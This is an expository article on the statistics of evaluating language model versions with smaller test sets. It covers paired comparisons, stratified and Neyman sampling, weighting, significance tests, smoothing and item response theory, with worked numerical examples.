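# Comparing language model versions with fewer test items: item response theory, sampling and control variates

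## What a shorter test must estimate and how much noise it carries

Developers use test suites to check how their large language models behave. A suite is a fixed set of items, each consisting of a prompt and a rule for scoring the answer. The rule may compare the answer with a key, run it as code, or have a second model, called a judge, decide whether it is acceptable. In the simplest case, an answer scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a model's pass rate is the share of items it passes.

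Developers often change a model by rewriting the rules it should follow, retraining it on new data or adjusting its reward signal, and each time they need to know whether its behaviour got better or worse. Running the whole test suite on every version would show this, but generating and scoring thousands of answers takes time and money. A compact set, a smaller group of items that stands in for the suite, is cheaper. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on this idea and cites work on popular suites for mathematics, general knowledge and long documents in which fewer than 20% of the items gave results close to those of the full set.

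Many of these methods use past results, which developers keep in a response matrix with one row for each model they have tested, one column for each item, and a pass or fail in each cell. The average of a column is the share of past models that passed that item. The average of a row is that model's pass rate, and comparing two versions of a model uses two rows.

### Four targets

Ling and colleagues define success as estimating the full suite's result to within a set tolerance while using fewer resources. The relevant result depends on the developer's decision, so a small test set that works well for one purpose can work poorly for another.

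The simplest quantity to estimate is one version's score. A developer who plans to publish "88% safe" needs the average itself to be accurate, so they must either select each kind of item in the same proportion as in the full suite or weight the results afterwards to restore those proportions.

A ranking of many models may stay correct even if the compact set is harder than the full suite, because every model's score falls. But a ranking can look accurate because it orders very different models correctly, and still fail to order two versions of one model, which usually have similar scores. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each, and could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking at the 95% level.

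The difference between two versions' scores depends only on the items that one passes and the other fails. A test set that separates a hundred past models well may contain few such items for these two versions.

Finding a new failure is different from estimating an average, because a single answer with working instructions for a weapon can stop a release whatever the pass rate. The test needs breadth, and a small random sample may well contain no example of a rare failure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of core tasks and previously observed failures, which developers rerun whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. This is a sensible way to catch old failures that come back, but the set has no items written for failures nobody has seen before.

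### An example with 6,000 items

Suppose a suite has 6,000 items in 12 categories of 500. The old version passes 90% of the items, the new version passes 88%, and 85% pass under both versions. An item is "broken" if the old version passes it and the new one fails it, and "fixed" if the old version fails it and the new one passes it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls a broken item a negative flip.

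| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 5,100 (85%) | 300 (5%, broke) | 5,400 (90%) |
| Old version fails | 180 (3%, fixed) | 420 (7%) | 600 (10%) |
| Total | 5,280 (88%) | 720 (12%) | 6,000 |

The net decline comes entirely from one of the twelve categories. In that category, 27% of items broke and 3% were fixed, or 135 items against 15, so its pass rate fell by 24 points. In each of the other eleven, 3% of items broke and 3% were fixed, or 15 items each way, so the pass rate did not change. Averaged over the twelve equal categories, the drop is 2 points.

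In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared two pairs of small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on 2,000 exam questions, with ten answers per question. Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 by 1.6 points overall, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Its score fell in physics and rose in law, economics and psychology. Qwen 3 beat Qwen 2.5 by 2.8 points overall but did worse in law.

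### The standard error of a score and of a difference

Draw $n$ items at random, run a version on them and take its pass rate. Another draw would have given a slightly different number. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, caused by which items happened to come up. For pass-or-fail items with pass rate $p$, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

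$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the old version and 400 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.10 / 400} = 0.015$, or 1.5 points. About 95% of draws give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which here is 2.9 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, halving it takes four times as many items.

Now compare the two versions. If each runs on its own random sample of 400, their errors are independent and the variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up:

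$$SE_{\text{separate}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0900 + 0.1056}{400}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

The noise is larger than the 2-point change the developer is looking for.

Running both versions on the same 400 items does better. Subtract the old result from the new one, item by item. Each broken item gives −1, each fixed item gives +1 and all the others give 0. The average of these numbers is the paired difference. If a share $b$ of items broke and a share $f$ were fixed, then

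$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + f - (f-b)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 + 0.03 - 0.0004}{400}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

Testing both versions on the same items reduces the variance of the difference because the versions tend to get the same items wrong. That variance is $\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$. The covariance is zero when each version gets a separate sample. On shared items it is $0.85 - 0.90 \times 0.88 = 0.058$, which lowers the variance per item from 0.1956 to 0.0796. Separate samples would need about 980 items per version to match the precision of 400 shared items.

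Pairing takes little extra work, because a developer usually has the old version's results on file and needs only 400 new answers. Comparing the new version's sample average with the old version's known 90% instead gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which is larger than the standard error with pairing in this example. Even with pairing, the 95% interval around a measured drop of 2 points runs from −4.8 to +0.8, so being sure of the sign takes more items.

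Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured paired noise for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the per-item variance of the paired difference on many suites is about $p(1-p)$, the same as for one model's score. For a pass rate of 90% and 400 items, this gives a standard error of 1.5 points, so an error of 1.4 points is roughly typical. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, and a safety suite could behave differently. Closely related versions can also agree far more than unrelated models do, which lowers the paired noise, so a single error bar beside each model can't serve every comparison.

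All these formulas assume that items are independent draws. A suite that rewords one harmful request twenty times violates this assumption. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test where many questions share a passage, the standard error tripled (from 0.44 to 1.34) once the calculation allowed for the grouping. The remedy is to treat each group as the sampling unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for example, resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases.

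### When the suite is the target and when it is a sample

The formulas so far also assume an endless supply of items. A suite is finite, and nobody sensible draws the same item twice, so each item in the sample leaves fewer unknown ones outside it. For a suite of $N$ items this multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

With 400 items out of 6,000, the factor is 0.933. This reduces the standard error by about 3%, from 1.41 to 1.36 points for the paired difference. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same correction to paired differences and reports a reduction of 5% for a tenth of the suite and 29% for half of it. When $n = N$, the error from drawing items disappears.

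Whether to apply the correction depends on what the developer wants to learn. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the suite, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. The correction applies when the developer wants to know whether a compact set can replace the full run, because that question concerns only the suite. If the developer wants to know whether users will meet worse behaviour, the suite is itself a sample, and even the full run gives an uncertain answer. In the running example, the drop across all 6,000 items is exactly 2 points on the suite, but as an estimate for similar prompts in general it has a standard error of 0.36 points.

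Wang argues that most test results should be treated as estimates of performance on new questions, since people rarely care about the particular ones asked. That seems right for a release decision but is too strict for checking a compact set, where the goal is to recover the full-suite result. The two uses need intervals of different widths. Zhou and colleagues examined the common shortcut of pooling all 495 runs of a model (99 problems, five runs each) as if they were independent. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set.

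Even the wider reading requires the suite to resemble a random sample of real use, and suites seldom do. The suite's designers chose to make its twelve categories equal in size. If the twelfth category made up 1% of real traffic and the other eleven shared the rest, the drop across that traffic would be 0.24 points rather than 2. Adding more items in the same proportions would not reveal this discrepancy.

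### Bias and variance

The traffic example is a case of bias. If we repeated the sampling procedure many times, bias would be the gap between the average estimate and the truth, and variance would measure the spread of the estimates. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, but a standard error reflects only the variance.

Suppose a compact set consists of 400 items drawn at random from the eleven stable categories. On average it gives a difference of zero, so its bias is 2 points. Its paired standard error is $\sqrt{0.06/400}$, or 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for a random sample from the whole suite. But its typical total error, which includes the bias, is about 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the random sample. Adding items from the same eleven categories would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Any method that picks items by how past models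 behaved accepts some bias in exchange for less variance, which reduces total error only if the bias stays small on the version under test.

Some biases cancel when two versions are compared. A small set of unusually hard items might lower both versions' pass rates by six points and leave the difference unchanged. But the bias cancels only if both rates fall equally, and a change to the model's rules or training can make one fall more than the other.

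### Repeated answers and judges

Besides the draw of items, a second source of noise is that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same version can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Let $V_{\text{item}}$ be the variance between items in their underlying chance of a pass, and $V_{\text{answer}}$ the average variance of a single answer around its item's chance. With $K$ answers to each of $n$ items, Miller shows that the variance of the average score is $(V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{answer}}/K)/n$. Repeats shrink only the second term, while new items shrink both. For a fixed budget of $B = nK$ answers, the variance is $(K V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{answer}})/B$, which grows with $K$, so one answer per item is best while unused items remain. The same holds for a paired difference, with the variances of the differences in place of those of the scores. Zhou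 and colleagues add the case where new items cost money to write. If an item costs $c_{\text{item}}$ and an answer $c_{\text{answer}}$, the best number of repeats is $\sqrt{V_{\text{answer}}\, c_{\text{item}} / (V_{\text{item}}\, c_{\text{answer}})}$. On their programming problems, repeats became worthwhile once an item cost about 3.5 times as much as an answer. Items from an existing suite cost nothing to write, so one answer per item is again best.

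Wang seems to disagree, since he finds that answer noise usually exceeds item noise in paired comparisons and recommends averaging over repeats. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing alone reduces the standard error of a difference from 6 points to 4, and pairing with averaging reduces it to 1 or 2. His advice fits his case, in which every item has already run and any further runs must be repeats. A developer who has used only 400 of 6,000 items would do better to run some of the other 5,600. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that running each question of the MMLU knowledge test three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the same budget mainly for new questions.

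Answer noise also makes it harder to tell which questions a new version broke or fixed. Cacioli compared the Llama pair using one run per version at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next word. Of the 329 questions that changed result, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change over ten sampled answers. The single-run comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. A list of broken questions from one run is therefore provisional, and repeating those questions a few times is useful even when the average doesn't require it. The null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* is a useful check. It compares two sets of answers from the same model, so any difference between them is noise.

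Miller advises against lowering the temperature for the whole test to reduce answer noise. Doing so can change the average score, and it can turn answer noise, which repeating each item would reduce, into differences between items, which repeating would not reduce. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in a Qwen model used as a judge. At a lower temperature, the model's verdicts became more repeatable, but their dependence on the wording of the judge's instructions rose nearly fivefold.

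Judges add error that a larger sample of items does not remove. Messing had three judge models score 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12 hazard categories. About 94% of the answers were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. When two versions are compared, a judge's strictness cancels out if it is the same for both. But if the judge gives higher scores to the new version because its refusals are longer, the difference looks exactly like an improvement. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) isolates this error, which is specific to how a given judge treats a given system, and shows that only adding judges, not items, reduces it.

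## Sampling test items at random within categories

A simple random sample of 400 items leaves the number from each category to chance. In the running example, a category of 500 items contributes 33 on average, but about one sample in 25 contains fewer than 23 or more than 44 items from that category. Stratified sampling fixes these numbers in advance. The developer divides the suite into strata, which are groups of items such as behaviour categories, and draws a separate random sample from each.

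### The procedure

1. Assign every item to exactly one stratum, using only information that exists before the new version runs, and count the items in each.
2. Decide how many items to draw from each stratum. If each stratum gets the same share of the sample as it has of the suite, that is 400 × 500/6,000 = 33.3 items per category, so eight categories get 33 and four get 34.
3. Draw that many items at random within each stratum, without replacement, and run both versions on them.
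4. Compute the paired difference in each stratum, multiply it by the stratum's share of the suite, and add up the results.

Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, address two practical problems. When a rule assigns a stratum more items than it holds, they take the whole stratum and reallocate the excess. Rounding can also leave a small stratum with no items, and the sum in step 4 then lacks a term. Every stratum therefore needs at least one item, or at least two if the developer wants to estimate how much results vary within it.

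*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) follows this procedure on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. It draws 1,497 questions in proportion to the size of each subject and scores six models on the same set.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, advise saving money by cutting examples within categories rather than dropping whole categories. They studied HELM, a broad suite with 65,000 examples in 16 core categories, called scenarios, using the scores of 37 models. They redrew the suite 1,000 times with replacement, resampling either whole scenarios or examples, and measured how much the rankings changed. Resampling scenarios changed the rankings a good deal, but resampling examples barely did.

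Flash-HELM, a shortened version of the HELM benchmark, first tests a model on a sample of 20 examples. It moves on to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all the examples only while the model might still rank near the top. On seven models outside the original analysis, it cut computation by a factor of up to 200 and kept the ranks close to the full result. That saving doesn't carry over to comparing two versions of one model, because they usually rank next to each other, and neighbours on HELM often swapped places even with all the examples.

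### Why stratifying removes only the variance between strata

Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two versions on item $i$ (−1, 0 or 1). Stratum $h$ holds a share $W_h$ of the suite, and its items have an average difference $\mu_h$ and a variance $S_h^2$ around that average. With $\mu$ as the average over the whole suite, and with large strata, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$S^2 \approx \underbrace{\sum_h W_h S_h^2}_{\text{within strata}} + \underbrace{\sum_h W_h(\mu_h-\mu)^2}_{\text{between strata}}$$

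A simple random sample of $n$ items has variance $S^2/n$, so both parts add noise. The second part does so because a draw that happens to contain too many items from a damaged category exaggerates the drop. The stratified estimate has variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat{D}) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}$$

where $n_h$ is the number of items from stratum $h$. Setting $n_h = nW_h$ turns this into $\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h S_h^2$, which is the first part alone. Fixing the number of items per category removes the luck in how many come from each, but the luck in which ones come up inside a category remains. (The correction for a finite suite multiplies both variances by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

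In the running example, the paired difference has a variance of 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 in each stable category and 0.27 + 0.03 − 0.24² = 0.2424 in the damaged one. The average variance within categories is (11 × 0.06 + 0.2424)/12 = 0.0752, and the variance between category means is (11 × 0.02² + 0.22²)/12 = 0.0044. These add up to the total of 0.0796 found earlier. Stratifying removes the second part, which cuts the variance by 5.5% and the standard error from 1.41 to 1.37 points.

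Sampling within categories reduces the variance very little, even in a suite where one category has lost 24 points. Most of the variance comes from individual items that break or get fixed within their categories. Pairing reduces the variance far more, from 0.1956 to 0.0796 per item. The six models on MMLU-Pro show the same pattern. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, a statistical model that allowed only for the subject gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models, close to the unpaired figure. Allowing for the individual question as well reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

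### Equal, proportional and Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation, used so far, gives each stratum items in line with its size. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. The running example has categories of equal size, so the two coincide. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the variance of the overall estimate for a fixed number of items. It sets $n_h$ in proportion to $N_h S_h$, the size of the stratum times its standard deviation, so that strata with more varied results get more items. Compared with proportional allocation it saves

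$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h (S_h - \bar{S})^2$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the weighted average of the standard deviations. If all strata vary equally, it saves nothing.

In the running example the standard deviation is 0.49 in the damaged category and 0.24 in the others, so Neyman allocation draws about twice as many items from the damaged one.

| Design, 400 items | From the damaged category | From each stable category | Variance per item | Standard error |
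|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 33, by chance | about 33, by chance | 0.0796 | 1.41 points |
| Proportional or equal | 33 | 33 | 0.0752 | 1.37 points |
| Neyman, true spreads | 62 | 31 | 0.0705 | 1.33 points |
| Neyman, wrong category favoured | 31 | 31, but 62 in one | 0.0788 | 1.40 points |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance by 11% when it uses the true spread within each category. But a developer who knew those spreads would already know which category had broken. Doubling the number of items sampled from the wrong category loses nearly all of the gain from stratifying.

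The usual remedy is to run a few items from each stratum first and estimate the spreads from those. This works badly when most results are the same. In the running example, five pilot items from a stable category include no broken or fixed item 73% of the time, and the estimated spread is then zero. A rule that used this estimate without adjustment would draw no more items from about eight of the eleven stable categories.

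Saldías and colleagues met a similar problem with real data. They tried to estimate the average expert rating of machine translations from a sample, treating each document as a stratum. For English to German, proportional allocation lowered the average error from 0.171 to 0.158. They then tried Neyman allocation, guessing the spread within each document from automatic quality scores, and the error rose to 0.213. Estimating the spreads from the human ratings as they came in raised it further, to 0.231. The methods ranked in the same order for Chinese to English.

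Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, offer a safer way to estimate the spreads during the test. After each result, their method draws a variance for each stratum from the range consistent with the results so far, then takes the next item from the stratum where it would most reduce the variance of the overall estimate under those draws. The range is wide for a stratum with few results, so the method keeps sampling from it. On a set of online comments, the method cut squared error by 7–14% compared with equal allocation, whereas simpler rules based on a sparse pilot could make the error more than ten times as large. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) also cites a proof that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than balanced allocation. The gain over proportional allocation is at most a few percent here, so the added complexity hardly seems worthwhile.

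Equal allocation matters more when categories differ in size. Suppose the damaged category held only 60 of the 6,000 items and the others 540 each. Proportional allocation would draw 4 items from it, and a simple random sample would miss it about one time in 60. Equal allocation would draw 33 and raise the variance of the overall difference by only about 4%. A developer who wants to know about each category should accept that increase.

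### Strata built from predicted results

Stratifying removes the variance between strata, so the average is most precise when each stratum contains items that will have similar results. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested this on 34 image-classification tasks with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They predicted the chance that CLIP would classify each image correctly, using either its own confidence or that of a larger CLIP model, and clustered the images into ten strata by that prediction. For comparison, they also formed strata from images with similar representations in the model. The table lists the squared error on four of the tasks, divided by that of a simple random sample of the same size.

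| Task | Similar images, proportional | Predicted success, proportional | Predicted success, Neyman | Calibrated prediction, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-1K (objects) | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| DMLab (game scenes) | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 1.01 |

The predictions in these columns come from the larger model. Grouping by predicted success cut the error by at least half on three of the four tasks, while grouping by appearance usually made little difference. On DMLab the predictions did not separate successes from failures, so proportional allocation did not reduce the error and Neyman allocation increased it. Calibrating the predictions, which means adjusting them until a predicted 80% is right 80% of the time, removed most of that increase, but Fogliato and colleagues used true labels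 for half of each dataset to calibrate. They recommend proportional allocation as the default.

Behaviour categories resemble the groups of similar images. They are useful for reporting but usually do little to reduce the variance. To help compare versions, a prediction would have to identify which items will change. Even with a good prediction, proportional allocation helps little, because the items the new version breaks and those it fixes partly cancel out within each stratum.

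Suppose a developer could identify a fifth of the suite that contains 80% of the changed items, with the same mix of broken and fixed items as the rest. Proportional allocation over these two strata would cut the variance by 1%. Neyman allocation would draw half the sample from that fifth and cut the variance by 36%. But if items in both strata actually changed equally often, the same allocation would raise the variance by 35%. Sheng and Lu found no universal signal that predicts which items will get worse, so a developer should test any such prediction on earlier pairs of versions before relying on it.

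### Weights for uneven draws

Whenever some items have a better chance of selection than others, a plain average of the results is biased. The remedy is to divide each result by its item's probability of selection, $\pi_i$:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{d_i}{\pi_i}$$

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. An item with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times, representing itself and nine similar items that were not selected. Under stratified sampling, $\pi_i = n_h/N_h$ for every item in stratum $h$, so the formula gives the same answer as step 4 of the procedure.

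In the variant with a damaged category of 60 items, equal allocation gives each sampled item from that category a weight of 60/33 = 1.8, and each sampled item from the other categories a weight of 540/33 = 16.4. The weighted estimate centres on the true drop of 0.24 points. A plain average of the 400 differences would centre on a drop of 2 points.

Weights can also make an estimate less accurate when each item has its own probability of being sampled. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, examined an estimator that samples an item more often when a smaller model is unsure of the answer. If the smaller model is confident about an item that the tested model is likely to fail, that item gets a very low probability and, if it is sampled, a very large weight. With a probability of one in a thousand, a single failure would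 count as 1,000 of 6,000 items. Two forms of this estimator did no better than simple random sampling on any of four test suites.

Liu and colleagues replaced it with five strata, so that all items in a stratum share one weight. They grouped the items by how much the smaller model's ten answers to each one differed in meaning. In tests on recent Qwen and GPT models, this cut the squared error with 70 items by up to 28% compared with a simple random sample. Their allocation also stays close to proportional, because it replaces the unknown spread with $\sqrt{p(1-p)} + 0.75$, where $p$ is the smaller model's average agreement with itself. The square root is at most 0.5, so no stratum is sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another.

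### The case for known probabilities

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) argue that all estimates of this kind should rest on a probability sample, in which every item has a known chance of selection above zero. The developer sets these chances by drawing items at random, so the estimate and its interval require no assumption about how the tested model behaves. A small set of items chosen to fit other models' results lacks this guarantee, and Kawano and colleagues cite evidence that such sets do not consistently outperform random ones on stronger models.

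Items that people choose to report also lack the guarantee. Kawano and colleagues show this with PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants rated 68,371 model responses from 1 to 100 and picked which response to continue with. The chosen responses averaged 81.7 and the rest 54.1. They sampled the rejected responses at nearly twice the rate of the chosen ones, as might happen if unhappy users complained more, then analysed the sample as if it were random, and the estimated average was too low. Larger samples did not remove the bias, but they narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, so far fewer than 95% of the intervals contained the true average.

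If half of all responses were chosen ones, the true average would be 67.9, but a sample this skewed would average about 63.8. Weighting would correct this bias exactly, because the experimenters know the selection rates. For user complaints or flagged conversations, nobody knows these rates, and they cannot be worked out from the ratings. Correcting the average with predicted scores does not remove the bias either, because the prediction errors come from the same skewed sample. Such reports are a good source of new test items, but a developer should keep them in a separate stratum and exclude them from the estimate for the suite.

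### What 33 items can show about one category

Stratifying guarantees 33 or 34 items from the damaged category, which matters more than the 5% cut in variance. On average, 33 of these items include about 9 broken ones and 1 fixed one. The standard error of the category's difference is $\sqrt{0.2424/33}$, or 8.6 points, so a measured drop of 24 points has a 95% interval from about −41 to −7 points.

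An exact test is safer with so few items. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives the formula for McNemar's test, which uses only the items that changed. If the change had no real direction, each of them would be as likely to break as to be fixed. With $B$ broken and $F$ fixed items,

$$P = \min\{1,\; 2\Pr[\text{Binom}(B+F,\, \tfrac{1}{2}) \le \min(B,F)]\}$$

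For 9 broken and 1 fixed, $P = 2 \times 11/1024 = 0.021$. That would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if the developer had chosen this category beforehand. But the developer is searching all twelve categories, so the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by twelve, to 0.0042, and the result no longer passes. Holm's correction relaxes the threshold for later results but holds the smallest $P$ to the same 0.0042. Meeting that threshold would take 9 broken items with none fixed, or 12 with 1 fixed. Over repeated draws, the damaged category passes the corrected threshold in about 28% of samples and the uncorrected one in about 67%.

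The correction is stricter than it needs to be here. Only about 2 of 33 items change in a stable category, and the test can't give a $P$ below 0.05 unless at least six change. Most stable categories therefore can't produce a false alarm, and even without the correction, the chance that any of the eleven does is below 1%. The chance would be higher on a suite where answers vary more from run to run. An uncorrected $P$ below 0.05 is a sensible reason to draw more items from that category. With 62 items, the typical result is 17 broken and 2 fixed, which gives a $P$ of 0.0007.

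The other way to get more from a few items per category is to borrow information from the rest. Kawano and colleagues do this by smoothing, which pulls each category's estimate towards the value that a regression across all categories predicts for it. The category's own result keeps the weight

$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v}$$

where $v$ is the sampling variance of that result and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true category values around the regression. The noisier a category's own result, the more it moves.

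They tried this on 9,324 questions of 34 types, estimating one model's accuracy on each type from a tenth of the questions, or about 27 per type. The typical error of the plain category averages was 8.2 points. Smoothing towards a common average lowered it only to 8.0. Also using each question's pass rate among earlier models and the grouping of the types into five larger benchmarks lowered it to 5.9, and the 95% intervals still contained the true accuracy about 94% of the time. On PRISM, in the quarter of categories with the least precise estimates, smoothing with predicted ratings and facts about each conversation narrowed the intervals from 15 points to 7.

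These gains are for one model's scores, and smoothing may not work as well for differences between versions. In the running example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.0044 and $v$ for the damaged category is 0.0073, so that category's own result gets a weight of only 0.37. Smoothing towards the common average of −2 would turn a measured drop of 24 points into one of about 10. The typical error would fall from about 4.3 points to 3.1 for each stable category, but it would rise from 8.6 to about 14 for the damaged category, which is the one the developer needs to see. Using pass rates from earlier models would not prevent this, because they don't reflect damage caused by the latest change. A developer who smooths category differences should therefore also keep the unsmoothed ones and use those to look for damage.

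## Fitting an item response model to past results

Past results show that items in the same category differ, but random sampling within categories treats them as interchangeable. On some items nearly every model gets the same result, whether a pass or a fail, and only part of the suite separates safe models from unsafe ones. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that describe each item by a few numbers estimated from past results. A developer can use those numbers to interpret a new version's answers.

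Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing. The share of questions a student answers correctly depends on how hard the exam was, which makes it difficult to compare students who sat different exams. In 1968 the statistician Allan Birnbaum published a model that separates a student's ability from the properties of each question, and in 1980 Frederic Lord published a book on its practical uses. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes the first uses on language systems. In 2016 John Lalor and colleagues used human answers to calibrate a test of text interpretation, and scored language systems on the human scale. In 2021 Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues used IRT to find informative examples and annotation errors in a leaderboard's data.

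### The models and their parameters

The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, gives each language model an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b_j$:

$$P_j(\theta) = \sigma(\theta - b_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a pass is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 95% when it is three units above. On a safety suite a pass is a safe answer, so a difficult item is one that even fairly safe models get wrong. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions might have a difficulty of −3, while the same request placed inside a long film script might have a difficulty of 1. A model with ability 0 would pass the first item 95% of the time and the second 27%.

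The two-parameter model adds discrimination $a_j$, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

$$P_j(\theta) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta - b_j)\big)$$

For example, two items might both have difficulty 0. The first asks for help tracking a former partner and has a clear scoring rule, so its discrimination is 2.5. The second is a vague question about medicine doses, and the verdict depends mostly on the judge's interpretation, so its discrimination is 0.4. If a model's ability rises from −1 to 1, its chance of passing rises from 8% to 92% on the first item, but only from 40% to 60% on the second. A pass or fail on the second item therefore gives little information about the model's ability.

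The three-parameter model adds a floor $c_j$ for passes by luck:

$$P_j(\theta) = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta - b_j)\big)$$

A multiple-choice question with four options has a floor $c_j$ of about 0.25, and an open question has a floor near zero. With a floor of 0.25, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives the slope at that point as $a_j(1-c_j)/4$, so this floor reduces the slope by a quarter and makes the item less informative.

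Open-ended questions can also have a floor if the judge is lenient. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT to eight safety benchmarks answered by up to 192 language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Adding a floor clearly improved the fit on only one, HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where they suspect the judging was lenient. They use the two-parameter model throughout.

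A model with several abilities replaces the single product with a sum. With two abilities and an intercept $k_j$,

$$P_j(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \sigma(a_{j1}\theta_1 + a_{j2}\theta_2 + k_j)$$

Let $\theta_1$ be strictness in refusing and $\theta_2$ truthfulness. A request for a phishing email might have $a_{j1} = 1.5$. The question "How do I kill a Python process?", on which a refusal counts as a fail, might have $a_{j1} = -1.2$. If both intercepts are 0, increasing strictness from 0 to 1 raises the chance of passing the first item from 50% to 82% but lowers the chance of passing the second from 50% to 23%, so an increase in a single "safety" ability cannot improve results on both.

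Adding the abilities together also makes them compensatory, meaning that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by voice when the face is hard to see. It is less clear whether truthfulness should make up for weak refusals on a safety item.

### Assembling the matrix and fixing the scale

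Suppose the developer in the running example has a table of results for 100 past models on the 6,000 items. A 1 must mean the desired behaviour for every item. Cells without a valid verdict stay empty, and the fit can skip them safely only if the gaps are unrelated to the results. If the developer ran the hardest jailbreaks only on strong models, the empty cells are not a random selection, and the Stanford AIMS Lab advises using a statistical model that accounts for why they are missing.

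Items on which every model got the same result also have to be removed, because they contain no information about how the models differ. Removing them left Fonseca Rivera and colleagues with 5,067 of their 5,255 items. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, dropped 1,685 of 20,986 items for this reason, many of them clear-cut safety items that every model passed. Removing these items does no harm when ranking past models, but a new version can still fail one, so a developer should keep a list of them and test them separately.

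The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so these have to be chosen. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving every discrimination. The scale is usually set so that the calibration models' abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation safer than the average calibration model. Abilities from two separate fits aren't comparable unless the developer links the scales, for example through items that both fits share.

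### Estimating the item parameters

The standard method, marginal maximum likelihood, looks for the item parameters that make the observed matrix most probable. With $x_{ij}$ as the result of model $i$ on item $j$ and $\phi$ as the normal distribution of abilities, it maximises

$$\prod_i \int \prod_j P_j(\theta)^{x_{ij}} \big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)^{1-x_{ij}}\, \phi(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it estimates how probable each ability level is for each model, given that model's answers and the current item parameters. Then it refits every item's curve using those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

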